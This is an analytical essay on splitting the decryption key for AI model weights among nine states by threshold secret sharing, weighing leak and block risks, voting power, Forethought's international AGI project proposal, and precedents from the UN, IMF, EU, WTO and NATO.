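To require one state's share of the key 13, the dealer draws a random number, say 6, and gives it to that state. The dealer then shares the remaining 7 among the other eight states with a threshold of five. Decryption takes the required state and any five of the others. The other eight learn nothing about the key by themselves, because the required state's number could have been anything from 0 to 16. The dealer can divide any of these numbers again in the same way.

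A rule of "six states, including two from each bloc" is just as easy to implement with three blocs of three states. The dealer splits the key, 13, into three numbers, such as 4, 15 and 11, whose sum of 30 leaves remainder 13 when divided by 17. Each bloc shares one number among its members with a threshold of two. Two states from each bloc already make six, so the overall threshold needs no extra step.

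It does with blocs of five and four. The dealer then splits one number among all nine states with a threshold of six, and splits a separate number within each bloc with a threshold of two. Each state holds two shares, or 64 bytes. To require one outsider's approval alongside six shares in total, the dealer would split one number among all nine states with a threshold of six and give every outsider a copy of a second number.

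Simmons, who worked at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, had treaties in mind for rules like these. In one example, an action needs two members of a Russian team and two of an American team, and extra Russians cannot make up for a missing American.

Benaloh and Leichter warn that most access structures would need impractically many shares when there are many participants, but nine states are few enough to avoid this problem. Even if the dealer split the key afresh for every coalition that can decrypt only with all its members, no state would hold more than 70 pieces, or 2,240 bytes in total.

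Some more sophisticated schemes aim to give each state only one key-sized share under a bloc rule, but the benefit is small compared with the risk. In *Cryptanalysis of a Class of Ideal Secret Sharing Schemes*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026) broke one such scheme the year it appeared. Its dealer publishes extra numbers alongside the private shares, which the designers had overlooked in their security analysis. Under a rule requiring six states with two from each bloc, any six states could have recovered the key, regardless of bloc. If one bloc had six members, any two states could have recovered it. For blocs of five and four, the scheme would have saved each state 32 bytes.

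### What unequal rules cost

Under an equal threshold, the smallest number of states that can leak the weights and the smallest number that can block decryption add up to n+1, and every other access structure gives a lower total. If the smallest group able to decrypt has L states, any L−1 states are too few, so the other n−L+1 can block by refusing together. The total therefore cannot exceed n+1, and it equals n+1 only if every group of L states can decrypt, which is an equal threshold.

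The next table compares several rules for nine states, again assuming that each state independently has a 10% chance of colluding and a 10% chance of refusing.

| Rule | Fewest to leak | Fewest to block | Chance of a leak | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any six states | 6 | 4 | 0.0064% | 0.83% |
| Any seven states | 7 | 3 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| Six, including one required state | 6 | 1 | 0.0043% | 10.5% |
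| Three shares for one state, one for the rest, threshold of eight | 6 | 2 | 0.0043% | 6.1% |
| Two from each of three blocs | 6 | 2 | 0.0022% | 8.2% |

Seven-of-nine is better than all three unequal rules on both counts. So if the states are equally reliable and independent, members who want more confidentiality should raise the threshold and keep the shares equal.

Unequal rules become worthwhile when the states differ. If the required state were certain never to collude or refuse, a leak would be impossible and the chance of a block would be only 0.5%. Bloc quotas help when whole blocs conspire. Suppose two blocs of three have agreed to leak the model, and each member of the third independently has a 10% chance of joining them. Under seven-of-nine, they need one recruit and have a 27% chance of finding one. A quota that made them recruit two would lower their chance of success to 2.8%.

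A required share is also a single point of failure. If each share has a 2% chance of accidental loss, as assumed earlier, the members have at least a 2% chance of losing the model for good, compared with about one in 54,000 under six-of-nine. The state that holds the required share could reduce this risk by dividing it among three of its own agencies, any two of which could act for the state.

### Why influence does not follow the number of shares

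Voting theorists measure a participant's influence by how often it is pivotal, meaning that adding its shares turns an insufficient coalition into a sufficient one. The Banzhaf index is the number of coalitions of the other participants for which a given participant is pivotal, divided by the sum of these counts for all participants. The Shapley–Shubik index is the probability that a given participant completes a sufficient coalition when participants join one by one in a random order.

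Suppose state A holds two shares, B, C and D hold one each, and the threshold is three. A is pivotal when it joins any of the six coalitions made up of one or two of the other states. B is pivotal in only two cases, when it joins A alone or C and D together, and C and D are likewise pivotal in two cases each. A therefore accounts for 6 of the 12 pivotal cases, which gives it 50% of the Banzhaf power, although it holds 40% of the shares.

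| Threshold | Who can decrypt | A's Banzhaf power | A's Shapley–Shubik power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A alone, or any two of the others | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | A and one other, or the other three | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | A and any two others | 40% | 50% |
| 5 | All four | 25% | 25% |

With a threshold of five, A's second share gives it no extra power, because every state must take part. Raising the threshold from three to four gives A a veto but lowers its Banzhaf power, because A then needs two partners instead of one. Neither index replaces checking which states can block.

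Both indices also ignore alliances. The Banzhaf index treats every coalition as equally likely, and the Shapley–Shubik index treats every order of joining as equally likely. They can help check whether a proposed distribution of shares does what its designers intended, but they cannot predict how governments will behave.

### Votes and keys in the Forethought proposal

Forethought's proposal for an international AI project, written by the philosopher William MacAskill in January 2026, combines very unequal votes with equal keys. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill describes the proposal as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, but it is specific enough to check.

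Votes would be based on ownership of the project. The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, which broadly means those that do not train frontier models without permission. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, though companies would get no votes. The United States could decide most questions alone, since these would need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the vote.

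The main text of the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, but the voting clause in its draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. Decrypting the weights requires two-thirds of the founders (the six-of-nine rule), regardless of how many votes they hold. The next table shows what various groups could do if the eight smaller founders had equal stakes (1.875% each) and voting countries bought all the equity for sale.

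| Group in favour | Votes | Passes under main text | Passes under draft clause | Can decrypt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | No | No | No |
| United States and five founders | 61.4% | No | No | Yes |
| All nine founders | 67% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Six founders without the United States | 11.3% | No | No | Yes |
| United States and all non-founders | 85% | No | Yes | No |

No release can pass without the United States, because everyone else together has only 48% of the votes. But any six of the other founders could decrypt the model anyway. In the last row, the draft clause would let a release pass that none of the other eight founders supported, but they could prevent it by withholding their key shares.

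The condition in the main text removes this second conflict. If six founders must agree to a major decision, every approved release has the support of enough founders to supply the key. Leaving the condition out of the treaty would affect the smaller founders' dignity, and it could also allow a release to be approved without enough founders willing to supply the key.

The founders together hold 67%, only a third of a percentage point above two-thirds. If New Zealand objected, the other eight would have 65.1% and need votes from non-founders. When only founders support a measure, New Zealand's 1.9% is therefore as necessary as the United States' 52%, and both power indices would give every founder one-ninth of the power.

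All this depends on what counts as the total, which a treaty would need to define as carefully as the fraction needed to pass a decision. If companies bought the whole 23% and their non-voting equity dropped out of the calculation, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. It could then pass major decisions alone under the draft clause. The same would be true before anyone had bought any equity, if unsold equity did not count.

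### Whether the key should follow the vote

There is a good case for making the two rules match. A key is supposed to enforce what the members agreed, and six governments with about 11% of the votes should not be able to open a model after a valid vote against releasing it. The mismatch would also put officials in a difficult position, because the draft treaty's governance clauses do not mention the keys. If a founder's partners asked for its key share after an American veto, nothing in those clauses would require it to refuse.

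The United States might also decline to sign. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the proposal, lists Shamir's scheme as one way to divide the weights but doubts that the United States would tolerate switches that let every founder shut down the project's data centres. A key that eight allies could use without American consent seems no easier to accept. Major states are likewise expected to demand a veto in work on flexHEGs, proposed hardware for enforcing AI agreements.

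The mismatch is at least partly deliberate, however. Forethought wants divided keys as protection against American defection, for example if the United States took full control of the data centres after the project succeeded. With a required share, the United States still could not decrypt the model alone, but it could deny the model to everyone else, which is the power that alarmed its allies in June 2026. The key is also one of the few controls the United States would not dominate, as it would already win ordinary votes alone and have half the project's computing power on its territory.

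No threshold scheme, including one with equal shares, could stop the United States from seizing a readable copy of a model already running on its territory. But equal shares could keep the model available to the other founders, because they would still have their own copies of the encrypted file and half of the computing power.

The equal rule also suits this membership fairly well. Five of the founders belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and might act together, but they would need a sixth state to decrypt. The other four, which Forethought chose for their role in making chips, are just enough to block decryption. Equal keys are worth more to the eight smaller founders than a match with the voting rule, provided the treaty says when a key-holder must contribute and when it must refuse.

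If the United States would not accept that, a reasonable compromise would be to give it three shares and each other founder one, with a threshold of eight. Six founders could decrypt if the United States were among them. Without it, all eight others would have to agree. The United States would have 27% of the shares, 24% of the power on the Banzhaf index and 33% on the Shapley–Shubik index. It could not block access alone, but it could do so with any one other founder, and four of them are its Five Eyes partners.

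## What voting rules in international organisations show

States have not tested a custody threshold under any treaty, but they have used vetoes, weighted votes and large majorities for decades. Each of these rules, like an access structure, determines which groups can act and which can block.

| Body and decision | Smallest group that can act | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, substantive decisions | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against | One permanent member, or any 7 members that do not vote yes |
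| International Monetary Fund (IMF), major decisions | Members with 85% of votes | The United States alone, or others with more than 15% |
| EU Council, most laws | 15 of 27 states with 65% of the population, or any 24 states | 4 states with more than 35% of the population, or any 13 states |
| Intelsat in 1964, important decisions | The United States and others with 12.5% of votes | The United States alone, or enough others to leave it short of 12.5% |
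| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | One state that asks | 31 of 41 Executive Council members |
| World Trade Organization (WTO), adopting a ruling | One member that wants it adopted | Every member, including the winner |

### Vetoes in the Security Council

Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, requires nine votes in the Security Council, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. The Council adopted resolution 2504 in 2020 although four of the five permanent members abstained, according to the website *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*.

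A required share is stricter than a Security Council veto because secret sharing has no equivalent of abstention. A state that stands aside withholds its share, just as one that objects does. If each of the five permanent members had held a required share, resolution 2504 would have failed, because four of them abstained.

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (The Procedure of the UN Security Council, 2026) counts 320 vetoes up to April 2026, which blocked 265 proposals. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 156 of them, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 22 and France 18. The Council adopted roughly 2,800 resolutions over the same period, so each permanent member vetoed about 2% of proposals on average, ranging from under 1% for France to about 5% for the Soviet Union and Russia.

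This is probably the closest available measure of how often states with a veto refuse, and it is well below the 10% assumed in the earlier calculations. If each of the nine custodians refused 2% of requests and the chance of collusion stayed at 10%, the break-even cost ratio for raising the threshold from six to seven would fall from 729 to about 10. But the true refusal rate is likely to be higher than 2%, because sponsors often drop or soften a text once they hear that a veto is coming. States also differ widely from the average. Britain and France have cast no vetoes since 1990, while Russia has cast 42, the United States 27 and China 19.

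A deadlock can produce an outcome that neither side proposed. On 30 October 2026, Russia vetoed an American draft resolution that would have ended the UN mission in Western Sahara the following April (Lederer, 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*). A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then failed with three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions, so the United States did not need its veto. The mission's mandate expired the next day. A deadlock over a custody request leaves the model locked, which suits any member that has a good model of its own.

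### The American share at the IMF

The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble and weights votes largely by members' contributions, called quotas. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025) gives the thresholds as 85% of votes for major decisions and 50% for most routine ones. The United States has 16.49%, which makes it the only member able to block a major decision alone. This is partly by design, as a 1978 amendment raised the highest threshold from 80% to 85%, which preserved the American veto as the US share of votes fell.

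The United States has delayed both of the International Monetary Fund's last two major financial reforms. A package agreed in December 2010 needed acceptance by three-fifths of the members, together holding 85% of the votes, and the United States had not accepted it by March 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014). The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* attributes much of the delay to a five-year struggle between the US executive branch and Congress.

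The next reform, a 50% increase in quotas agreed in December 2023, needs consent from members with 85% of the quotas. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) reports that 132 members with 72.78% had consented by late October 2025 and 59 had not. The United States has 17.42% of the quotas, according to Ethiopian Business Review's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November* (2026). Its consent alone would bring the total to 90.2%, whereas consent from all the other 58 members would bring it to only 82.58%.

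The Biden and Trump administrations both asked Congress to authorise the increase. The journalist David Lawder reported that a spending bill passed in March 2026 left it out, and the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) records that the deadline was extended again, to 15 November. A government that wants to cooperate can therefore be blocked by its own legislature. Custodians could reduce this risk by obtaining parliamentary approval when they ratify the treaty, so that no legislature has to vote on each decryption.

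The Fund could wait because it had extended most of its temporary loans from members and considered itself adequately funded. States that needed a locked model would have no comparable fallback unless they had kept an older model running.

### Two conditions in the EU Council

The Council of the EU, where national ministers vote on laws, requires support from 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states (Council of the EU, *Qualified majority*), so any 24 states can pass a law, whatever their size. Otherwise, Germany, France and Italy could block laws together, since they have well over 35% of the population.

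Custodians could borrow the clause to limit a large member's power to block. The compromise suggested earlier gives the United States three shares and each other founder one, with a threshold of eight, so the United States could block access with one partner. If the treaty also let any seven founders decrypt, which would require a second set of equal shares, the United States would need two partners to block.

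| Rule | Fewest to leak | Fewest to block | Chance of a leak | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three American shares, threshold of eight | 6 | 2 | 0.0043% | 6.1% |
| The same, or any seven founders | 6 | 3 | 0.0044% | 2.3% |

Assuming the usual 10% figures, the extra clause cuts the chance of a block by more than half and hardly affects the chance of a leak. The political drawback is that seven founders could decrypt over American objections, whereas the original compromise required all eight.

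The EU also requires support from 20 states instead of 15 when a proposal does not come from its own executive or foreign policy chief. A custody agreement could do something similar by giving a neutral secretariat one share. With ten shares and a threshold of seven, six states could decrypt with the secretariat's agreement, or seven without it.

About 80% of EU legislation passes by qualified majority. According to EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote*, opponents with at least 55% of what they would need to block a law can ask for a postponement while the Council looks for a solution. This gives a minority some influence without a veto. Custodians could allow such a pause for a routine request, but probably not in an emergency.

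### Intelsat's falling majority

Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network, weighted votes by each country's expected use. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed American support plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the additional share fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days.

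Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%. A united Europe could therefore delay a launch for two months, but could not stop it if those three sided with the United States. Most decisions were unanimous. The prospect of losing after 60 days may have encouraged the Europeans to settle, though unanimity could equally mean that the members seldom disagreed.

A threshold on a key cannot fall over time in this way, because the mathematics does not measure time. A secretariat could hold one share and promise to contribute it only after 60 days, but nothing in the key would stop it from contributing it on the first day.

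The allies accepted American dominance in 1964 partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped its vote at 40% however much it used the system. Custodians might want the same bargain, with provisional terms now and fairer ones later, but old key shares still work after a treaty changes. Resharing leaves the key unchanged, so any six states that secretly kept their old shares could still decrypt the model under the old rule. To be certain of raising the threshold, the members would have to encrypt the model under a new key and destroy every copy of the old encrypted file, and nobody can verify that every copy is gone.

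### Making members vote to stop something

Some treaties make an action harder to block by letting it go ahead unless enough members vote against it. Under the trade rules that preceded the WTO, a ruling needed consensus to be adopted, so the country that lost a dispute could block it. Since 1995, a ruling has taken effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, which has never happened.

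Appointing judges to the WTO's Appellate Body still required ordinary consensus. The United States blocked appointments, and by December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear a case. This restored much of the old veto, because a losing country could file an appeal that nobody could hear, and the ruling could not take effect while the appeal was pending.

Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted UN sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear agreement. Sievers and Daws (2015) explain in *Will the Iran Plan of Action "snapback" provision have a wider impact* how the sanctions could return. If any party to the agreement reported that it believed Iran had seriously breached its commitments, the Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return automatically. A single permanent member, which could normally veto new sanctions, could therefore force the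 old ones to return by vetoing that resolution.

France, Germany and Britain used the procedure in 2025. Only four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted and nine voted against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A later attempt to extend the relief failed by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. No member needed to use a veto, and the sanctions returned at the end of September.

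Enforcing the sanctions proved difficult. China and Russia maintain that the procedure was invalid and that the whole resolution has since expired (Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026)). Almost a year later, the committee that oversees the sanctions had no chair and no panel of experts (The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026)). The dispute also kept the Council from agreeing on who would chair its other committees. The elected and incoming members called this the longest such delay in the Council's history (quoted in The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026)). On 17 September 2026, eleven members voted to renew the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the renewal (Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in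 contentious session* (2026)).

In both cases, members who could no longer block the main decision blocked something it depended on. Publicity did not deter them much either. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the General Assembly met two weeks after the September veto to examine it. Russia used its veto again over Western Sahara a month later.

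The Chemical Weapons Convention has perhaps the strongest reversed default. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in the territory of another member, which cannot refuse. Under Article IX, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within twelve hours to stop it. The inspection therefore proceeds if at least eleven members do not vote to stop it.

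Making a procedure hard to block is evidently not enough to make states use it. No state requested a challenge inspection in the first quarter-century of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but it did not deter Syria, which used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Members investigated that use through specially created missions instead. Governments may have feared that challenge inspectors would arrive too late and find nothing, which would discredit the accuser.

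### A reversed default for model weights

Custodians could agree that a request for access counts as approved unless six of the nine states object within 48 hours. A state that wanted to refuse would then have to persuade five others to object or openly break the treaty, instead of just failing to reply. Decryption would still require six shares, whatever the voting rule.

The change might still be worth making. If it halved each state's chance of refusing to contribute, from 10% to 5%, the chance of a block under six-of-nine would fall from 0.83% to 0.064%. Assuming it would halve refusals is optimistic, because governments are readiest to break a treaty over the requests that matter most.

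The members could implement the default by depositing decryption shares in advance with a secretariat, which would combine them unless enough states objected in time. The shares would not work on any other model, but the secretariat, or a thief who broke in, could decrypt this one at any time, so the threshold for that model would fall from six to one.

A reversed default also treats silence as consent, so an attacker who cut several governments' communications could stop them from objecting. A wrong approval does limited harm in the WTO, where members can remove a tariff imposed under a bad ruling. An unjustified inspection also does limited harm, mostly wasting time and exposing some secrets. But members cannot withdraw weights once they have been decrypted. They should therefore use a reversed default to establish a duty to contribute, but still require six live shares for decryption.

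### Fixed criteria and the IAEA fuel bank

An organisation can also avoid voting on each request by setting criteria in advance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to fuel one typical large reactor. A country can buy from the reserve if a disruption has cut off its supply and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another state. It must also have accepted full IAEA safeguards, the agency must have found no diversion of nuclear material there, and the agency's Board of Governors must not be considering any safeguards issue concerning the country. The Director General decides whether a request meets the criteria, without a Board vote on each sale.

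The bank received its uranium in 2019, and no country drew on it in the following five years. This is not a sign of failure, because the bank was meant only as a last resort, but it means nobody has seen the criteria applied under political pressure.

A custody agreement could use similar language. For example, members might have to contribute their shares if a supplier had cut off a member's access for seven days and that member had kept to the agreement. The American cut-off of June 2026 would have met the first condition on 19 June, eleven days before the United States withdrew its order. Members can easily check whether a service is running. A criterion such as "national emergency" would invite disputes like the one that followed the Iran sanctions, where the trigger depended on one party's beliefs about another's conduct.

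Even precise criteria leave some room for politics, since a majority of the IAEA's Board could make a country ineligible by keeping a safeguards complaint open. The analogy is even weaker for delivery, because the IAEA already owns the uranium and can ship a measured amount. After certifying a request, a custody secretariat would still have to collect six shares from governments, and would then release the whole model.

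### Outvoted members and missing shares

Most of these organisations can act against a minority because they need nothing more from it. An outvoted IMF member has already paid in its quota, so the Fund can lend that money over the member's objections. Outvoted custodians, however, still hold their key shares at home, and four of them can keep the model locked even if doing so breaches the treaty and courts rule against them.

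States can also ignore a vote, as China and Russia have done with the sanctions on Iran, so that some governments apply the sanctions and others do not. Decryption cannot be partial in this way. The Security Council can lift sanctions or create a new mission for Western Sahara if its members change their minds, but no later vote can undo a decryption.

Security Council voting records, like those of the General Assembly, contain no evidence about collusion among custodians. Nine Council members cannot pass a resolution in secret and expect anyone to obey it, but six custodians could decrypt a model and use it in secret.

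## How a pivotal key-holder can bargain by refusing

A government may withhold its key share even when it does not object to a request, hoping the others will offer it something. Whether this works depends mainly on how many other shares are available.

### The price of a share

Suppose one of the nine states urgently needs the model and access is worth 90 units to it, while the other eight neither gain nor lose from the decryption. Under six-of-nine, the requester needs five shares besides its own. If exactly five other states are willing to contribute, each is pivotal and can demand payment, because the model stays locked without its share. If all six states are equally patient and equally good at bargaining, they should split the 90 units evenly, so the requester keeps 15 and pays out 75.

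If six others are willing, the requester can drop whoever asks for the most, so the six undercut one another until each gets almost nothing for its share.

The next table shows how often each situation arises if every other state has a 10% chance of refusing regardless of payment. It assumes an even split when all the willing states are pivotal, and free shares when at least one willing state is not needed.

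| Threshold m | A share to spare | All willing states pivotal | Blocked outright | Requester's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 96% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 87 |
| 8 | 43% | 38% | 19% | 43 |
| 9 | 0% | 43% | 57% | 4 |

If nobody charged for a share, the requester's average gain would be about 90 units under six-of-nine, 73 under eight-of-nine and 39 under unanimity. Bargaining reduces that gain very little under six-of-nine, but by about 30 units under eight-of-nine and 34 under unanimity. The payments go to other members, so the group as a whole doesn't lose them, but they give any state that expects to need the model a strong reason to want spare shares.

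Competition also fails if the sellers agree on a price. This takes four sellers under six-of-nine but only two under eight-of-nine. In Forethought's proposed membership, the four founders outside the Five Eyes could compete to supply the sixth share the allies need, or they could bargain together.

### What bargaining theory adds

The even split was an assumption, whereas Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, derived the division from the rules of procedure. In the simplest version of their model, a member chosen at random proposes how to divide a fixed benefit, and the others vote on the proposal without amending it. If it fails, a proposer is again chosen at random. Nobody receives anything until a proposal passes, and each round of delay multiplies the value of the benefit by δ, a number below 1.

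Every member can expect 1/n of the benefit on average if bargaining continues, so a proposer can buy a vote for δ/n. It buys only as many votes as it needs. Under simple majority rule, according to the notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2011), the proposer keeps 1 − δ(n−1)/2n. With a threshold of m it needs m−1 other votes, so it keeps

1 − δ(m−1)/n

Suppose the nine states are dividing 90 units and δ is 0.9, which makes the price of a vote 9 units.

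| Threshold m | Proposer keeps | Partners paid 9 units each | States that get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 45 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 27 | 7 | 1 |
| 9 | 18 | 8 | 0 |

Before anyone knows who will propose, each state can expect 10 units whatever the threshold. A higher threshold spreads the same total more evenly and leaves fewer states out. In laboratory tests by Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), proposers took more than their partners, and groups that could not amend proposals moved towards the smallest winning coalition. However, the results differed from the theory in important quantitative ways.

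A state with more shares can demand more for its approval. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) found in *Legislative Bargaining* that, in a similar model, a voter's power is proportional to its weight, because a proposer can usually replace one heavy voter with several light ones. If the United States held three of eleven shares, it could expect about 27% of the benefit.

In these models, the first proposal passes because each party knows the least the others would accept. Real governments hide their minimum, and refusing for a long time is one way to convince others that it is high.

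George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) focuses on what participants want from a policy rather than on what someone might pay them. A veto player is anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows or their views move further apart. Suppose the nine states are deciding how many data centres may run the model, and each prefers a different whole number from 1 to 9. Each state favours whichever option is closer to its own number. Under six-of-nine, the states can change any existing limit below 4 or above 6. Under eight-of-nine, they can change only limits below 2 or above 8, and under unanimity they cannot change any limit from 1 to 9.

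Tsebelis argues that adding a veto player whose views lie between those of the existing ones makes no difference. This is reassuring about moderate new members only if they base their refusals on the merits of a proposal. A moderate government whose key share is required can still demand concessions in return for using it.

Both theories assume that members carry out whatever they decide. Maggi and Morelli (2006) dropped that assumption in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* because nobody can force a sovereign state to comply. An outvoted state will cooperate only if its future benefits from the organisation are worth more than what it loses by complying now. Suppose it would lose 50 units once by complying, and membership brings it 10 units a year. If it values each year's benefit at 90% of the previous year's, its future benefits are worth 90 units today, and it complies.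 At 80%, they are worth only 40, and it refuses or leaves. Unanimity avoids the problem because it never requires a state to act against its current wishes, and Maggi and Morelli found it the best rule under a wide range of conditions.

Dividing the key weakens this argument for unanimity, because six willing states can release the weights without the other three. The other states' compliance matters again if the treaty lets fewer than six states approve a release, or treats silence as approval, because some of the shares must then come from governments that opposed it.

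### Sweden's wait to join NATO

NATO needs the consent of every member to admit a new one, which made Sweden's application a 30-of-30 decision. Sweden and Finland applied on 18 May 2022, according to International IDEA's *Sweden* (2024), and by October only Turkey and Hungary had not ratified Sweden's accession. *Türkiye Approves Sweden's Accession to NATO* (2024), from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, lists Turkey's main demands as tougher action against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), the expulsion of Turkish citizens it considered terrorists, and an end to restrictions on its arms industry.

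Turkey then obtained concessions in three stages. In NATO's *Trilateral Memorandum* (2022), Sweden and Finland promised to act against the PKK, handle extradition requests quickly and maintain no arms embargo on Turkey. By the following summer, Sweden had amended its constitution and resumed arms exports to Turkey, and a joint statement published by NATO (2023) added further promises. Finally, three days after Turkey's parliament ratified Sweden's accession, the United States approved the sale of up to 40 F-16 fighters and 79 upgrade kits. Bloomberg's *US Approves F-16 Sale to Turkey After NATO-Sweden Accord* (2024) called this a "delicately orchestrated arrangement".

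| Date | What Turkey obtained | What Turkey gave |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June 2022 | Swedish and Finnish promises on the PKK, extradition and arms exports | Support for inviting both countries to join |
| 10 July 2023 | Annual security talks with Sweden, a NATO counter-terrorism post and Swedish help with its EU application | A promise to send Sweden's accession to parliament |
| 23–26 January 2024 | American approval of the F-16 sale | Ratification, by 287 votes to 55 |

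The jets are the clearest side payment in the episode, because Turkey had wanted them since 2021, before Sweden applied, and Sweden could not supply them. Finland had joined in April 2023 without meeting all of Turkey's demands. Turkey may have demanded more from Sweden because it could, but it also had a stronger complaint against Sweden, where Kurdish groups had considerable freedom to operate.

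Hungary's demands were vaguer. According to PISM's *Sweden Becomes a Member of NATO* (2024), Hungary wanted less Swedish criticism of its democratic standards. Its government had promised not to be the last to ratify, but it was. On 23 February 2024, Sweden's prime minister visited Budapest and agreed to sell Hungary four more Gripen fighters. Three days later, Hungary's parliament approved the accession by 188 votes to 6 (AP, *Hungary's parliament ratifies Sweden's bid to join NATO*, 2024). Hungary was buying the jets, so the sale may have been more of a face-saving gesture than a payment for ratifying. Sweden joined on 7 March, almost 22 months after it applied.

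Turkey was able to get separate concessions for an invitation, a promise and a ratification. Custodians could avoid making concessions at each step by offering them only in exchange for a valid decryption share, which a neutral combiner can check before releasing what was agreed.

### Hungary's vetoes in the European Union

The EU still requires unanimity for most foreign policy and for each step in admitting a member. Between 2011 and March 2026, its members used their vetoes 48 times, and Hungary cast 21 of them, according to figures from the political scientist Michal Ovádek reported by Euronews (2026). In *Tracking EU Member States’ Vetoes*, Ovádek warns that such counts are too low. A government that expects another to veto a measure can stay quiet and still get the result it wants. Buying off the one visible holdout among nine custodians might therefore just lead another to refuse openly.

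In December 2025 the EU agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic did not support the loan, so the other 24 members agreed to bear the cost (Meduza's *EU approves large loan to Ukraine and 20th sanctions package against Russia* (2026)). Hungary promised not to obstruct the loan, but it kept its veto even though it was exempt from the cost. On 23 February 2026 it blocked both the loan and a new set of sanctions on Russia, as Euromaidan Press' *Hungary blocks EU sanctions AND $106 billion loan for Ukraine* (2026) reported.

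Hungary wanted Ukraine to resume sending Russian oil through the Druzhba pipeline, which had stopped in late January after a Russian strike. Ukraine did so on 22 April, and EU ambassadors approved both measures the same day. *Oil for a loan* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, suggests that Ukraine had used the damage to try to end the transit for good, since it would not let outside observers inspect the pumping station. Each side may therefore have been withholding something the other needed.

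Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, blocked the first group, or cluster, of Ukraine's EU membership negotiations for two years. After Orbán lost an election, his successor, Péter Magyar, kept the veto. Magyar agreed to open the cluster in June 2026 after Ukraine promised wider language and education rights for its Hungarian minority. Ukraine refused to guarantee the minority either seats in parliament or cultural autonomy, according to OSW's *Hungarian–Ukrainian agreement on the rights of national minorities in Ukraine* (2026).

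Even after the concessions, Hungary blocked Ukraine's accession process again in September (Euronews, *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process*, 2026). In October, after Ukraine changed its minority-language rules, Hungary let half of the remaining clusters go ahead but refused the last two (Zoria, *Ukraine’s last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut*, 2026). Diplomats expected Hungary to lift those objections on 20 November (Euronews, *Hungary to drop veto on opening full EU talks with Ukraine*, 2026). Magyar still intends to put Ukraine's final accession to a binding referendum, so Hungary keeps a last chance to refuse.

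### Telling a holdout from a principled refusal

Critics called this blackmail, but part of Hungary's complaint was sound. Tárnok (2026) recounts in *Assessing the June 2026 Minority-Rights Agreement Between Hungary and Ukraine* that the Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional experts, had criticised Ukraine's language laws since 2017. But Orbán's party also used hostility to Ukraine in its election campaign. European Pravda's *Will Hungary lose its EU veto power and which countries oppose it* (2025) describes a pattern of Hungary trading vetoes for EU money.

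A custodian might refuse because it wants fighter jets in return or because it thinks the model could help someone build a biological weapon. In both cases, the combiner is missing a share, and cryptographic proofs can establish who withheld it but not why. Members choose a high threshold partly so that a few cautious governments can stop a dangerous release, so any measure that weakens holdouts may also weaken those governments' ability to do so.

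The best evidence of why a government is refusing is what would change its mind. A government worried about safety should accept stronger safeguards or a narrower use, but not an unrelated payment. However, a government seeking concessions can present its demands as safety measures, for instance by insisting that the model run only in its own data centres.

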